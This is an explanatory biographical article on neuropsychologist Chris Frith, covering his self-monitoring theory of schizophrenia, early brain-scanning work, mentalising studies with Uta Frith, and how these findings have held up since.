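# Chris Frith: a career from schizophrenia research to social cognition and AI consciousness

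## Who is Chris Frith, and how did he come to study the brain?

Chris Frith (born 16 March 1942) is a British neuropsychologist and an emeritus professor at University College London (UCL). Neuropsychologists study how the brain produces thought and behaviour, often by working with people whose brains don't function normally. Frith began by studying schizophrenia, and explained some of its symptoms as a failure to keep track of one's own actions. He took up brain scanning early, and with his wife, the developmental psychologist Uta Frith, he studied how people understand one another. He also wrote a 2023 report with 18 others on whether AI systems could be conscious.

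### From physics to psychology

Frith left school planning to study mathematics and physics. In his gap year a friend of his father's told him about cybernetics, the study of how machines and animals use feedback to control their behaviour, and about information processing, the idea that perception and thought are operations on signals. He told Workman (2010), in *The man who looks inside people's heads*, that he found both far more interesting than physics, but he still went to Cambridge in 1960 to read physics. There he learned that he could take psychology as a half subject after a year. His tutor knew about the option, but said he had not expected any of his students to be "crass enough" to want it.

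The psychology Frith was taught suited him because he had come to the subject through cybernetics. He heard lectures by Richard Gregory, who worked on visual perception, Donald Broadbent, who had described attention as a filter in front of a channel of limited capacity, and William Hick. Hick's law states that the time a person needs to choose grows with the logarithm of the number of options, so each doubling of the options adds roughly the same delay. This work treated the mind as a system with measurable capacities, and psychologists could draw its parts as boxes joined by arrows without asking where in the brain each part was. Frith told Workman that when he started in psychology he did not really think about the brain at all.

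Frith's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a second-class degree from Christ's College in 1963, with papers in mathematics, physics, psychology and crystallography. The degree was not good enough to take him straight into research. He told Kuper-Smith (2022), in the podcast interview *59. Chris Frith*, that clinical training was his way back into research. He joined a hospital board's scheme as a probationer clinical psychologist and took the University of London's diploma in abnormal psychology in 1965. Frith (2009) recalled in *Making up the mind* that the course lasted only 13 months. Uta Frith (2020), who took it the year after him, remembered it in *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography* as a rare chance to train alongside both clinicians and researchers. Chris Frith's teachers soon advised him to leave patients to others and do research, advice he still thinks was right.

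He stayed at the Institute of Psychiatry in London for a PhD on individual differences in motor skill, which he finished in 1969. His supervisor was Hans Eysenck, a personality psychologist and well-known critic of psychoanalysis. The papers Frith lists from those years include work on the effect of nicotine on finger tapping and on the pursuit rotor, a task in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a target moving round on a turntable. He and Eysenck later wrote a book on "reminiscence", a puzzling finding from this research that people often perform better after a rest than they did when they stopped practising. This work had little to do with psychiatry, but movement later became part of his account of schizophrenia.

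Eysenck's department had separate corridors for clinical and experimental psychologists. Frith had a room in the experimental corridor and hardly ever spoke to the clinicians. He said his work on schizophrenia started "almost by chance" when Eysenck assigned him the topic.

### His posts

Chris Frith's member page at Academia Europaea, the European academy of scholars, lists the same dates as his CV for every post from 1970 to 2007. The later dates come from his home page and the institutions themselves.

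| Years | Post | Where |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–65 | Probationer clinical psychologist | South West Metropolitan Hospital Board |
| 1965–70 | Research worker | Institute of Psychiatry, London |
| 1970–75 | Lecturer in psychology | Institute of Psychiatry, London |
| 1975–92 | Medical Research Council (MRC) scientist; senior scientist from 1980, special appointment from 1989 | Clinical Research Centre, Northwick Park Hospital |
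| 1992–94 | MRC special appointment | Cyclotron Unit, Hammersmith Hospital |
| 1994–2007 | Professor of neuropsychology and deputy director | Functional Imaging Laboratory (FIL), Queen Square, London |
| 2007 to now | Emeritus professor | UCL |
| From 2007 (since ended) | Niels Bohr Visiting Professor | Aarhus University, Denmark |
| 2011–13 | Two-year fellow | All Souls College, Oxford |
| 2014 to now | Honorary research fellow | Institute of Philosophy, University of London |

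### How schizophrenia led to the brain

The MRC, a public body that funds much of Britain's medical research, ran a unit at Northwick Park to look for the biological basis of schizophrenia. The unit employed one or two people from each discipline that might help, including neuroanatomy, biochemistry and comparative psychology. This was a change from Eysenck's department. Frith told Kuper-Smith that he had coffee every day with people from about eight fields, and that everyone there had to talk to the others.

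He also had unusual access to patients. His laboratory was in the middle of the acute psychiatric ward, and bored patients would knock on the door to ask whether he had an experiment for them. Some patients were on placebo in the unit's drug trials, so he could test people who were taking no antipsychotic medicine, which he thinks would be almost impossible today. Antipsychotic drugs can themselves affect movement and attention, so it is hard to separate the effects of the illness from those of the treatment when testing only medicated patients.

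These patients often described strange experiences. Psychiatrists call the experiences that schizophrenia adds, chiefly hallucinations and delusions, *positive symptoms*. Negative symptoms are losses, such as a dwindling of speech or of the will to act. On his home page, *Chris Frith FRS FmedSci FBA*, Frith describes hallucinations as mistaken perceptions and delusions as mistaken beliefs. A patient who hears a voice in an empty room is hallucinating. If she concludes that a government department is sending the voice, she also has a delusion. Frith stresses that both firmly resist change, even when they conflict with what everyone else perceives and believes.

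Frith thought psychology could help explain the symptoms of schizophrenia, though he never expected it to explain the whole disorder. He told Workman that this work made him think about the brain. His interest also came partly from colleagues. In 1976 he published a *Lancet* paper with the psychiatrists Eve Johnstone and Tim Crow and two others on cognitive impairment in chronic schizophrenia and the size of the cerebral ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. The group used computed tomography, which builds a picture of the brain's anatomy from X-rays but does not show its activity. Frith believes they were the first to scan such patients that way.

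Meanwhile, psychologists were starting to link the boxes in their box-and-arrow diagrams of the mind to places in the brain. Cognitive neuropsychologists in the 1970s studied people with brain injuries. They reasoned that if damage in one place removed one ability and spared the rest, that ability probably had its own box and a rough location in the brain. In the 1980s the American psychologist Michael Posner and his collaborators drew the same sort of diagram from scans of healthy volunteers. Frith told Kuper-Smith that he thought this "absolutely wonderful". He had already taken part in one early study with the new kind of scanner, which his group had to go to Hammersmith Hospital to use. When the Clinical Research Centre closed, for reasons he calls mainly political, and the schizophrenia unit broke up, he chose to join the Cyclotron Unit at Hammersmith. His CV dates the post from 1992,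 but he was publishing scanning studies by 1991.

### What the scanners measure

The Hammersmith scanner used positron emission tomography, or *PET*. The volunteer receives a small dose of a radioactive tracer, often water containing radioactive oxygen. Blood carries the tracer into the brain, and more of it arrives where blood flow is greater. As the tracer decays, it emits positrons. Each positron meets an electron almost at once, and the two turn into a pair of gamma rays travelling in opposite directions. A ring of detectors round the head picks up the pairs, and a computer works out where they came from. This form of oxygen loses half its radioactivity in about two minutes, so the scanner had to be near a cyclotron, the machine that makes it. To study a mental process, researchers scan people during two tasks that ideally differ only in that process, then compare the maps of blood flow.

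PET exposes volunteers to radiation, and the safety rules tightened while Frith was using it. They first excluded women of childbearing age, then limited each volunteer to one session a year, and finally to one session in total. In the early days, measuring blood flow properly also required a line into an artery in the arm, which is unpleasant and riskier than a line into a vein. A colleague later showed that the results were just as good without it.

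Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or *fMRI*, needs no tracer. It works because oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood behave slightly differently in a magnetic field. When a patch of brain becomes more active, the vessels around it deliver more oxygen-rich blood than the tissue uses, and its signal rises. Because fMRI doesn't expose volunteers to ionizing radiation, researchers can scan the same person many times. PET is still used for some work, such as studies of the chemical messenger dopamine.

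PET measures blood flow in the brain, and fMRI measures the change in blood oxygen it causes. Neither records nerve cells firing, which takes thousandths of a second, while the blood takes several seconds to respond. A bright spot on a brain map therefore means that the blood supply to that area differed between two conditions, and researchers must infer what the area was doing from the tasks. This is presumably why Frith was unenthusiastic about stronger magnets when Workman asked him about progress in scanning. He said the important developments for a psychologist were in the design of experiments and, to some extent, in the statistics.

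In 1994 he helped found the FIL, now the Wellcome Centre for Human Neuroimaging at UCL, and worked there until he retired in 2007.

### From single brains to several

After retiring, Frith kept working much as before, but for different employers. The Danish National Research Foundation funded a visiting professorship at Aarhus from 2007 to 2011, with a grant of about 15 million kroner for a project called "Interacting minds". An anthropologist, Andreas Roepstorff, led the group, which also included political scientists and theologians. Frith told Kuper-Smith, with some amusement, that the university's psychologists were the only group that took no interest.

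Two ideas run through the work of these years. The first is *mentalising*, also called theory of mind, which Uta Frith defines as the ability to attribute mental states such as intentions and beliefs to others. For example, when a man stops at his front door and pats his pockets, his neighbour can infer that he thinks he has lost his keys. She can do this even if she knows he is wrong because the keys are hanging in the lock.

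*Metacognition* is the monitoring and judging of one's own mental processes. For example, a witness who picks a face from a line-up and says she is only fairly sure is judging how reliable her perception and memory were. Frith ran a series of seminars on metacognition at All Souls. In a 2014 paper, he, the philosopher Nicholas Shea and others proposed that people can put such judgements into words because saying how sure they are lets a partner in a shared task decide whose view should count for more.

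He is still working on this. His University of London staff page, *Professor Chris Frith*, lists a 2026 paper in *Current Biology* in which he and two colleagues found that changes in how confidently people express themselves in public can alter how confident they feel when alone. The page mentions no new post in 2025 or 2026. He remains an honorary research fellow at the Institute of Philosophy. All Souls College's *Professor Chris Frith* gives the same title, but the Royal Society's *Professor Chris Frith FBA FMedSci FRS* gives "Professorial Fellow". The Royal Society also still lists him as a visiting professor at Aarhus, although Uta Frith wrote in 2020 that both their positions there had officially ended and that they went back every year. His term on the Royal Society's Human Transformation committee ended in November 2025.

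### Honours

The Royal Society elected Frith a fellow in 2000, and the British Academy did so in 2008. The Academy of Medical Sciences dates his fellowship there to 1999 in *Professor Chris Frith FRS FBA FMedSci*, though lists differ by a year. He was president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness in 2001. In 2009 he won the Fyssen Foundation's international prize for his work in neuropsychology and shared the European Latsis Prize with Uta Frith. The two also shared the 2014 Jean Nicod Prize, a French award that comes with a series of public lectures. Their lectures were titled "What makes us social?", and Chris Frith gave two of the four, according to the Institut Jean Nicod's *Prix et Conférences Jean Nicod 2014* (2014).

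The best-known item on the list is an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. Frith and six UCL colleagues won the 2003 prize for medicine for a study of London taxi drivers, published in 2000. Eleanor Maguire, the lead author, scanned the brains of 16 black-cab drivers, as Improbable Research's *Celebrating the taxi-driver brain researcher* (2011) recounts. She and her colleagues found that part of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that serves memory and navigation, was larger in the drivers than in other people. Frith told Times Higher Education, in *Night of the Ig wannabes*, that people had once believed the brain stops growing at about age six, and he compared the drivers to songbirds, whose hippocampus grows and shrinks as they relearn their songs each year. Maguire died in January 2025, and Frith wrote the Royal Society's memoir of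 her, published in July 2026.

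## How did he explain the symptoms of schizophrenia?

Frith thought even the strangest symptoms of schizophrenia came from faults in ordinary mental processes. His best-known theory, the *self-monitoring account*, is that patients lose track of their intentions and so mistake their own actions for someone else's. He later treated this as part of a wider problem with how the brain checks its perceptions and beliefs against evidence.

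### Northwick Park and the 1976 scans

Frith developed the theory in Tim Crow's unit at Northwick Park, where he had a purpose-built laboratory on the acute ward.

Crow was interested in long-stay patients who did very badly on cognitive tests. Some insisted they were only a few years older than when they entered hospital, though decades had passed. According to Palaniyappan and Liddle's *Seminal contributions of Timothy J. Crow* (2025), this led him to question the usual assumption that such patients had no obvious brain damage.

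Johnstone and her colleagues tested that assumption in a 1976 CT study of severely impaired patients from Shenley Hospital. *Mood Stabilizers in Psychiatric Disorders and Mechanisms Learnt from In Vitro Model Systems* gives the sample as 17 patients and eight controls. Relative to brain size, the patients' cerebral ventricles were larger than the controls'. Patients with the largest ventricles also tended to do worst at tasks such as counting down in sevens or recalling something after a delay.

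At the time, people were arguing over whether schizophrenia was an illness. The Scottish psychiatrist R. D. Laing described psychosis as a sane response to an insane society. Johnstone recalled in *Scottish independence*, an article on Edinburgh psychiatry, that she had to prove her opponents wrong. Later studies conflicted, but a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, confirmed the enlargement and found it smaller than the 1976 scans had suggested. Other disorders can also change the brain's structure, so doctors still diagnose schizophrenia from symptoms and history.

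In 1978 the group published a trial testing how antipsychotic drugs work. Flupentixol comes in two forms, only one of which blocks dopamine receptors in the brain. Only that form relieved psychosis, and it worked mainly on positive symptoms. In 1980 Crow proposed that schizophrenia might involve two disease processes. His type I syndrome consisted of positive symptoms and involved dopamine, while type II consisted of negative symptoms and probably involved changes in brain structure. Frith used the same division in his own theory.

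### The self-monitoring account

None of this explained what patients told him. Fletcher and Frith (2009), in *Perceiving is believing*, asked, "How can dopamine cause a voice or a belief?" Frith (2005), in *The neural basis of hallucinations and delusions*, argued that psychology could connect the brain disorder to such experiences. He disagreed with the psychiatrist and philosopher Karl Jaspers, who had thought they were beyond understanding.

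He got a clue from the German psychiatrist Kurt Schneider, who had listed the hallucinations and delusions he thought were specific to schizophrenia. Frith noticed that in most of them, patients misperceive something they are doing themselves. One patient said, "my fingers pick up the pen, but I don't control them". This is a *delusion of control*, the belief that an outside force is producing one's own actions.

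In *The positive and negative symptoms of schizophrenia* (1987), Frith distinguished responses to outside events, such as catching a falling cup, from willed actions, which start from a person's own goals. A healthy brain can keep track of what the situation calls for, what the person intends and which action it has selected. Frith proposed that in patients with positive symptoms, intentions still lead to actions, but the brain does not monitor those intentions correctly.

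When a patient wants to write something down, she forms the intention to pick up a pen, and her brain selects a reaching movement and sends the command to her arm. Normally, an internal monitor registers both the intention and the selected action, the two match, and she experiences the movement as her own. If the monitor fails to register the intention, she still picks up the pen as she intended. But as far as she can tell, she never decided to do it, so she concludes that something else moved her arm.

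Frith also used this scheme to explain negative symptoms. He thought that willed intentions no longer form properly in type II patients, so they say and do little without a prompt from outside. He also thought that antipsychotic drugs, by blocking dopamine, make patients somewhat like people with Parkinson's disease, who have trouble starting willed actions. Patients who start fewer willed actions will less often find themselves doing something they weren't aware of intending. If this is right, the drugs relieve the symptom without repairing the faulty monitor.

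Frith and Done (1989), in *Experiences of alien control in schizophrenia*, tested the theory on 23 unmedicated, acutely psychotic patients and on healthy people. Participants controlled a projectile on a computer screen in a task designed to produce many mistakes. The key measure was whether they corrected a wrong movement when they could not see its result, which they could do only if they knew what movement they had just made.

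Healthy people corrected themselves, and so did many of the patients. Patients who felt that an alien force controlled their thoughts and actions were significantly less likely to do so. The other patients were also acutely ill and unmedicated, so it is hard to attribute the difference to drugs or to psychosis in general. But the alien-control patients were only a subgroup of the 23 patients, so the result depends on few people.

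Frith brought these ideas together in his 1992 book, *The Cognitive Neuropsychology of Schizophrenia*. He used self-monitoring to explain hallucinated voices and *thought insertion*, the experience of having someone else's thoughts in one's mind, and speculated about the brain systems involved. He also suggested that patients have a more general difficulty representing mental states, which would give them problems with mentalising.

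### Prediction and tickling

In 1987 Frith described a check on intentions, but his later papers describe a check on predictions, an idea he took from engineering approaches to the control of movement. Signals from a moving limb take time to reach the brain, so a brain that waited for them would always correct its movements too late. Instead, a mechanism called a *forward model* uses a copy of each motor command, the *efference copy*, to predict where the limb will go and what the movement will feel like. A *comparator* compares this prediction with the sensations that arrive. If they match, the brain weakens the sensations and the person feels that the movement was hers. If they don't match, she feels the sensations at full strength, as she would if somebody else had moved her arm.

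In *Abnormalities in the awareness of action*, Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith (2002) suggested that people are aware of only some parts of this system. They used it to explain phantom limbs as well as delusions of control.

It may also explain why people can't tickle themselves. In 1998 the same three researchers put six healthy volunteers in an fMRI scanner, with a rod that could brush a piece of foam against the left palm. In one condition the volunteers moved the rod with their right hand, and in another the experimenter moved it. In a third the volunteers moved the rod but the foam didn't touch their palm, and in the fourth they rested. By comparing the four conditions, the researchers could separate the effect of touching oneself from the effects of movement alone and touch alone.

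The secondary somatosensory cortex, which processes touch, was less active when the volunteers touched themselves than when the experimenter touched them. But its activity fell with any movement, whether or not the foam reached the palm, so the drop could be a general effect of moving. Part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, was less active during movements that produced a touch than during movements that didn't. This is better evidence for prediction because the activity depended on the consequences of the movement, and the researchers proposed that the cerebellum supplies the prediction.

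In a separate experiment, they used robots to delay the touch by up to 200 milliseconds after the hand moved. The longer the delay, the more it tickled, which suggests that the brain predicts the timing of a touch quite precisely. The scanning result is less certain, because it came from only six people and the few later scanning studies of self-touch have given contradictory results about which brain areas are involved.

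The 1998 volunteers did not have schizophrenia, but Frith's 2005 review covers later experiments with patients. People with delusions of control rated a touch from their own hand and the same touch from someone else as equally intense. In Marc Jeannerod's laboratory in Lyon, healthy people noticed when the image of their moving hand was more than 15 degrees or 150 milliseconds off. Patients were worse at noticing such distortions, especially those with delusions of control.

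But patients' predictions don't fail altogether. In another experiment, patients drew circles while a computer distorted what they saw of the movement. Those with positive symptoms adjusted their movements normally, but were worse than healthy people at noticing the distortion. Their brains evidently predicted well enough to guide the hand, so the problem seems to lie in their awareness of what they were doing.

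### Mistaking inner speech for a voice

Most people talk to themselves silently. In Frith's account, if the brain fails to recognise this inner speech as its own, the person may hear it as somebody else's voice. He cites a 1949 report of a patient who whispered that a woman knew all about aviation, then said aloud that she had heard the voices say she had a knowledge of aviation.

In one of its first PET studies, Frith's group looked for inner speech in patients who were hearing voices. He told Workman that suitable patients were hard to find, because they had to hallucinate for about half of an hour-long scan and be willing to hold down a button whenever they heard voices. The scans showed activity in brain areas that produce speech as well as areas that receive it, as one would expect if the patients were talking to themselves without realising.

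The scans are fairly weak support because they suggest that patients produce speech when they hear voices, but not that a failure of monitoring makes the speech seem to come from someone else. Experiments on speaking aloud come closer to showing such a failure. The auditory cortex normally responds less to sound while a person is talking. Judith Ford and her colleagues found that this reduction was missing in patients with schizophrenia, especially those who hallucinated. They also found that electrical activity in frontal and temporal areas was more closely coordinated during speaking than during listening in healthy people, but not in patients. Fletcher and Frith still treated the inner-speech explanation as unsettled, and cited studies for and against it.

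### Objections and Frith's reply

In *Phenomenology and delusions: Who put the "alien" in alien control?*, Pacherie, Bayne and Green (2006) ask why a patient whose movement feels unfamiliar thinks someone else is controlling it. Neurological cases show why this needs explaining. After certain kinds of brain damage, a person can develop an *anarchic hand*, which grabs doorknobs or scribbles with a pencil against the person's wishes. Such people try to restrain the hand, and usually say that something is wrong with it, not that someone else is moving it. Patients with delusions of control do what they intended and don't try to stop, yet say that an alien force is responsible. Damage to the parietal lobe can also impair the prediction of movement without causing the delusion.

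In 2005 Frith answered by adding a second fault. Patrick Haggard and his colleagues had found that when people press a button to sound a tone, they perceive the press and the tone as closer together in time than they were. The same thing happens when they watch another person press the button, but not when a machine does it. The effect therefore seems to depend on a person acting, but not on which person. Early results suggested that it was exaggerated in schizophrenia. Frith reasoned that a patient might have a strong feeling that somebody is acting, but no feeling of being in control himself, and so attribute the action to someone else. This would explain the alien agent, but only if patients also showed the exaggerated effect when they watched other people, which researchers had not yet established.

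Thought insertion is harder to explain. When an arm moves, the brain can compare predicted sensations with real ones. Vicente, in *The comparator account on thought insertion, alien voices and inner speech*, asks what the equivalents would be when someone makes a judgement, which involves no obvious motor command and no sensation to predict. There is also a risk of infinite regress, because if every thought needs a prior intention, and intentions are thoughts, each intention needs another before it. Inner speech may be easier for the theory to explain, since it could use some of the commands for speaking aloud. *A new comparator account of auditory verbal hallucinations* (2014) develops a version of the theory along these lines.

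Frith returned to the theory in a 2011 paper on "the comparator model 20 years on". According to Vicente, Frith now accepted that it could not explain thought insertion. He also pointed out that if patients could not predict their movements at all, they would be clumsy, and they aren't. He concluded that their automatic predictions are intact and that the problem is in their conscious experience of acting. Newer experiments suggested that patients predict the sensory effects of their actions less precisely, and that patients with less precise predictions have more severe delusions of control. Such patients may rely more on outside cues to judge who performed an action.

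This was a considerable retreat from a single explanation for all the symptoms. Frith had once hoped that schizophrenia would help him understand consciousness, but by 2009 he had come to think that schizophrenia would make sense only once people understood consciousness better.

### Perception as inference

Self-monitoring also did little to explain some common delusions. A man who suddenly believes that his neighbour is poisoning him has not mistaken his own action for someone else's. Frith's popular book *Making Up the Mind* (2007) starts from the broader idea that perception is a kind of unconscious inference, which the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed in the 19th century. A small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image on the eye, so the brain has to work out which it is by combining the image with other cues and with what it already expects. In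 this view, a perception is a belief about the world to which the brain assigns a very high probability.

Frith combined this with Bayes' theorem, which gives the amount by which new evidence should change a belief. For two competing explanations, A and B:

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if A is true ÷ probability of the evidence if B is true)

Psychologists have used a game to study how deluded patients do this. One urn holds 80% blue balls and 20% red, and the other holds the reverse. The experimenter draws balls from one of them, and the patient has to say which urn it is. At the start the odds are even. A blue ball is four times as likely to come from the mostly blue urn, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of that urn by four. After one blue ball the probability that it is the mostly blue urn is 80%, and after two it is about 94%.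 Deluded patients decide after significantly fewer balls than other people and are more confident in their answer. Once they hold a strong belief, they also tend to discount evidence against it.

Fletcher and Frith considered whether patients might have two separate faults, one in perception and one in belief. This explanation works for some people with brain damage. Many people have a paralysed arm, but only a few deny that the arm is theirs, so those few presumably have a second problem. In schizophrenia, however, false perceptions and false beliefs are so intertwined that two unrelated faults seemed unlikely to have occurred together by chance.

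They proposed a single fault in how the brain uses *prediction errors*, the differences between what it expects and what it gets. In their account, the brain is a series of levels, each predicting the activity of the level below. Errors pass upwards and prompt the level above to revise its predictions. Lower levels deal with sights and sounds, and higher ones with beliefs about the world. If the error signals are wrong, a patient may perceive things that aren't there, find great significance in ordinary events and adopt strange beliefs to explain them. Hallucinations and delusions would then differ mainly in the level at which the faulty signals have their effect. The comparator remains in this account as one of many points at which the brain compares a prediction with a sensation.

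The theory needs few assumptions, but it has to explain why patients adopt delusions so easily and then hold on to them so firmly. If their brains give too much weight to every surprise, patients should abandon delusions as easily as they form them.

### Recent evidence

Researchers still use the comparator model, though fewer accept it in Frith's original form. *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025) calls his theory outdated but seminal. *Working Memory as a Candidate Mechanism Linking Aging and the Sense of Agency* (2026) still counts the comparator model among the most influential explanations of the *sense of agency*, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Experiments consistently show that distorting or delaying the feedback from an action weakens this feeling. But researchers are re-examining one of the main pieces of evidence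 for the model, that sensations feel weaker when people produce them themselves.

The experiments in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) challenge the model more directly. Goals and predictions usually coincide, since a person who presses a light switch both wants and expects the light to come on. They differ when, for example, someone tries an old key, wanting the door to open but not expecting it to. If the sense of agency depends on goals, she should feel that she opened the door when the key works. That would be evidence against the prediction version of Frith's theory, but weaker evidence against his 1987 version, in which the brain keeps track of what the person intended.

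The Bayesian account has become a large research programme. Sterzer, Adams, Frith and colleagues called it a successful approach in *The Predictive Coding Account of Psychosis* (2018). Its supporters disagree about what goes wrong in psychosis. Some model it as prior beliefs carrying too little weight compared with the senses, which is close to Frith's 2009 suggestion that prior expectations no longer constrain what patients perceive. Others think that when patients fail to predict the effects of their own actions, their brains compensate by relying too heavily on expectations about the outside world, and that this produces hallucinations and delusions of control.

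## What did brain scanning and his work with Uta Frith show about other minds?

Frith used the new scanners to look for the brain activity involved in making a free choice. Then, prompted by Uta Frith's research on autism, he looked for the activity involved in thinking about other people's thoughts. In retirement he studied what happens when two people work on the same problem.

### From Hammersmith to Queen Square

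When the centre at Northwick Park closed, Frith moved to the MRC Cyclotron Unit at Hammersmith Hospital, which he remembered as the only place in Britain with PET at the time. The neurologist Richard Frackowiak led the group, which included the psychiatrists Karl Friston and Ray Dolan and the language researcher Cathy Price. Friston developed statistical parametric mapping, a method that divides the brain into thousands of small volumes and tests whether blood flow in each one differed between two tasks. Frith, who had always done the maths in his previous unit, told Kuper-Smith that his job now was to suggest impossible things to Friston, who then did them.

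He had hoped to scan people with schizophrenia, but soon decided it was too early. Nobody knew enough about how brain activity relates to thought in healthy people to say what was abnormal in a patient, so most of his scanning studies used healthy volunteers.

The group also wanted to use fMRI, but researchers in a neighboring Hammersmith unit, which took MRI pictures of the brain's anatomy, were deeply suspicious of the new method. They had shown that people's heads move slightly in time with a flashing light, and that this movement alone could produce what looked like activity in the visual cortex. The MRC was worried enough that researchers came from abroad, many from the United States, for a meeting on the problem. Supporters of fMRI replied that sounds produced a signal in the auditory cortex and finger movements produced one in the motor cortex. Head movement could explain all three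 results only if the head moved differently each time and each movement created a false signal in just the right place. Head movement is still a problem in fMRI, but it could not account for that pattern.

While the MRC hesitated, the Wellcome Trust, a charity that funds medical research, decided it wanted an imaging department. Frackowiak proposed having PET and MRI together, and the Trust paid for what became the FIL. The group recruited Bob Turner, who knew about fMRI, but nearly everyone else came from Hammersmith. The move to Queen Square took a year longer than planned because the deeds of the building had disappeared and, as Frith tells it, Parliament had to act in case an owner turned up. He thinks the FIL succeeded largely because its members were working together before it existed.

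### Choosing an action

Frith's theory of schizophrenia depended on a distinction between willed actions and responses to outside events. In *Willed action and the prefrontal cortex in man* (1991), he and his colleagues used PET to look for that distinction in healthy volunteers. In each of six tasks, the volunteers responded to a series of stimuli by speaking a word or lifting a finger. The stimulus determined the response in the routine tasks, but the volunteers had to choose their response in the willed tasks.

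Blood flow increased in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area towards the front and side of the brain, both when people chose a word and when they chose which finger to move. It also fell in other areas, which varied with the type of response. The obvious interpretation was that the prefrontal area was involved in willing any kind of action. However, samples in this period were very small. The same team's *A PET study of word finding* (1991), which reported increased activity in the same area on the left when people came up with words for themselves, had four subjects.

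Other laboratories repeated the finding, so interpreting it turned out to be a bigger problem than small samples. Lau, Rogers and colleagues (2004), in *Willed action and attention to the selection of action*, pointed out that a person who chooses freely also has to pay more attention to the choice. If she wants her choices to look random, she also has to remember what she did on earlier trials. Either demand could raise prefrontal activity without any special contribution from the will.

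They tested this with fMRI on 12 people, who moved a cursor to one of several abstract images. On some trials, participants chose freely. On others they found the image that matched the cursor, which took attention but left no choice, and on the rest they went to an image already highlighted. No image appeared on more than one trial, so there was little point in remembering earlier choices. Free choice and matching both raised activity in the prefrontal area, and the increases did not differ significantly. A different region, the *pre-supplementary motor area* on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, was more active during free choice than during matching. Twelve people are too few to rule out a small difference in the prefrontal area, but the result undermines the idea that its activity in 1991 reflected free choice as such.

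Later studies have mostly supported Lau's group. Seghezzi, Zirone and colleagues (2019), in *The Brain in (Willed) Action*, pooled 17 scanning studies of the intention to move and 14 of the sense of agency. The pre-supplementary motor area belonged to the network specific to intention, while some prefrontal regions were common to both. *Voluntary action as problem-solving* (Seghezzi, Yon and Haggard, 2025) again compared chosen with instructed actions, but used puzzles instead of finger-lifting. Its 26 volunteers rearranged coloured balls on pegs, solving half of the puzzles themselves and following move-by-move instructions for the rest. Frontal and parietal areas, including the pre-supplementary motor area, were more active when people found their own solutions. But the volunteers could see the goal and plan ahead only in the puzzles they solved themselves, so the comparison mixes choosing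 with planning, much as Frith's had mixed choosing with attention.

### Finding a place for mentalising

The idea for Frith's best-known scanning study came from the work of his wife, Uta Frith. In 1985 she, Simon Baron-Cohen and Alan Leslie tested whether autistic children understand that someone can hold a false belief. The children watched a doll called Sally put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll, Anne, moved the marble to a box, and the experimenter asked where Sally would look for it when she came back. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Of 20 autistic children, 16 pointed to the box. Most children in a second group, who had Down syndrome, answered correctly, although their measured intelligence was lower than the autistic children's.

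This suggested that the autistic children had a specific problem with mental states. In other experiments, autistic children could sabotage a rival but had trouble deceiving one, and could put pictures of physical events in order but not pictures of a story about beliefs. Frith thought that if mentalising could fail while similar kinds of reasoning survived, the brain might have a system devoted to mentalising.

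Fletcher, Happé and colleagues (1995), in *Other minds in the brain*, went looking for that system with PET at Hammersmith. Both Friths were among the authors. Six men, aged 24 to 65, had 12 scans each, and during each scan they silently read two short passages and answered a question about each. The passages were of three types:

- Some stories made sense only if the reader worked out what a character was thinking. In one, a policeman shouts at a man to stop because he has dropped his glove. The man has just robbed a shop, and gives himself up.
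- "Physical" stories also needed some inference, but not about anyone's mind. In one, a burglar avoids an alarm beam, steps on something soft and furry, and hears the alarm go off.
- The third type was a string of unrelated sentences.

Harder mentalising stories would have invalidated the comparison, so the researchers first tested the material on 60 other people. This group answered all three types about equally well and read the mentalising stories slightly faster than the rest.

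Both kinds of story activated the temporal poles, at the front tips of the temporal lobes, and two other areas more than unrelated sentences did. Only the mentalising stories activated a part of the left medial prefrontal cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobe. The rise in blood flow there was small, under 2% at its peak, from 54.4 millilitres per 100 millilitres of tissue per minute for unrelated sentences to 55.3 for mentalising stories. The posterior cingulate cortex, further back, also responded more to mentalising stories than to physical ones.

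Fletcher and colleagues had tested six men on one kind of task, so they could not tell whether the area handled mental states or something else the stories required, such as interpreting a remark in context. They asked for replications using other material, such as silent animations. Frith presented the result at the FIL's opening conference before it was published. Years later an eminent guest told him "we all thought you were mad" for trying to find a brain area for such a vague concept.

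### How the result has held up

Later work has supported the area's role. In *Reading the mind in cartoons and stories*, the Friths and their colleagues used fMRI to compare a cartoon task with a story task, and found overlapping activity in the medial prefrontal cortex. This makes it unlikely that the 1995 result was due to reading. The group had also given the original stories to five people with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis then used for autistic people with average or higher intelligence. These five showed no activity related to mentalising in the area the first study had identified, but normal activity right next to it. With only five people in one group and six in the other, a shift of that size could easily be due to who happened to take part.

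Researchers no longer attribute mentalising to one small area. They now regularly find a network that also includes the posterior cingulate cortex and, on both sides of the brain, the *temporo-parietal junction*, where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Some think the right temporo-parietal junction is more specific to beliefs, and that the medial prefrontal cortex responds to many kinds of information about people. Schurz and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a hierarchical model of social cognition*, pooled scanning studies of mentalising and empathy and concluded that both terms cover several processes, which draw on different combinations of brain areas depending on the task.

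*The impact of extensive medial frontal lobe damage on "Theory of Mind" and cognition* (Bird et al., 2004), which Uta Frith co-wrote, describes a woman whose stroke had destroyed much of the medial frontal cortex on both sides. She had no significant difficulty with mentalising tests, although scans show that this area is active when people think about minds. Frith's claim to Kuper-Smith that the 1995 finding "has held up quite well" is right about where the activity is, but less secure about whether people need that area to mentalise.

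### Too little mentalising, or too much?

Frith was studying mentalising in schizophrenia over the same years, and his patients did badly on the tests too, but he thought they failed for the opposite reason. He told Workman that autistic people don't realise that others have intentions, while people with schizophrenia see intentions that aren't there. A paranoid man who sees two strangers laughing on a bus knows that they have thoughts, but may be wrongly convinced that they are laughing at him.

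Frith doubts the objection that such a man has a problem with inference in general, because people with positive symptoms can reason very well about other things. He recalled a talk about the urn game, in which deluded patients decide after seeing fewer balls than other people do. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist in the audience, said that the patients were deciding at the right point and everyone else was too cautious.

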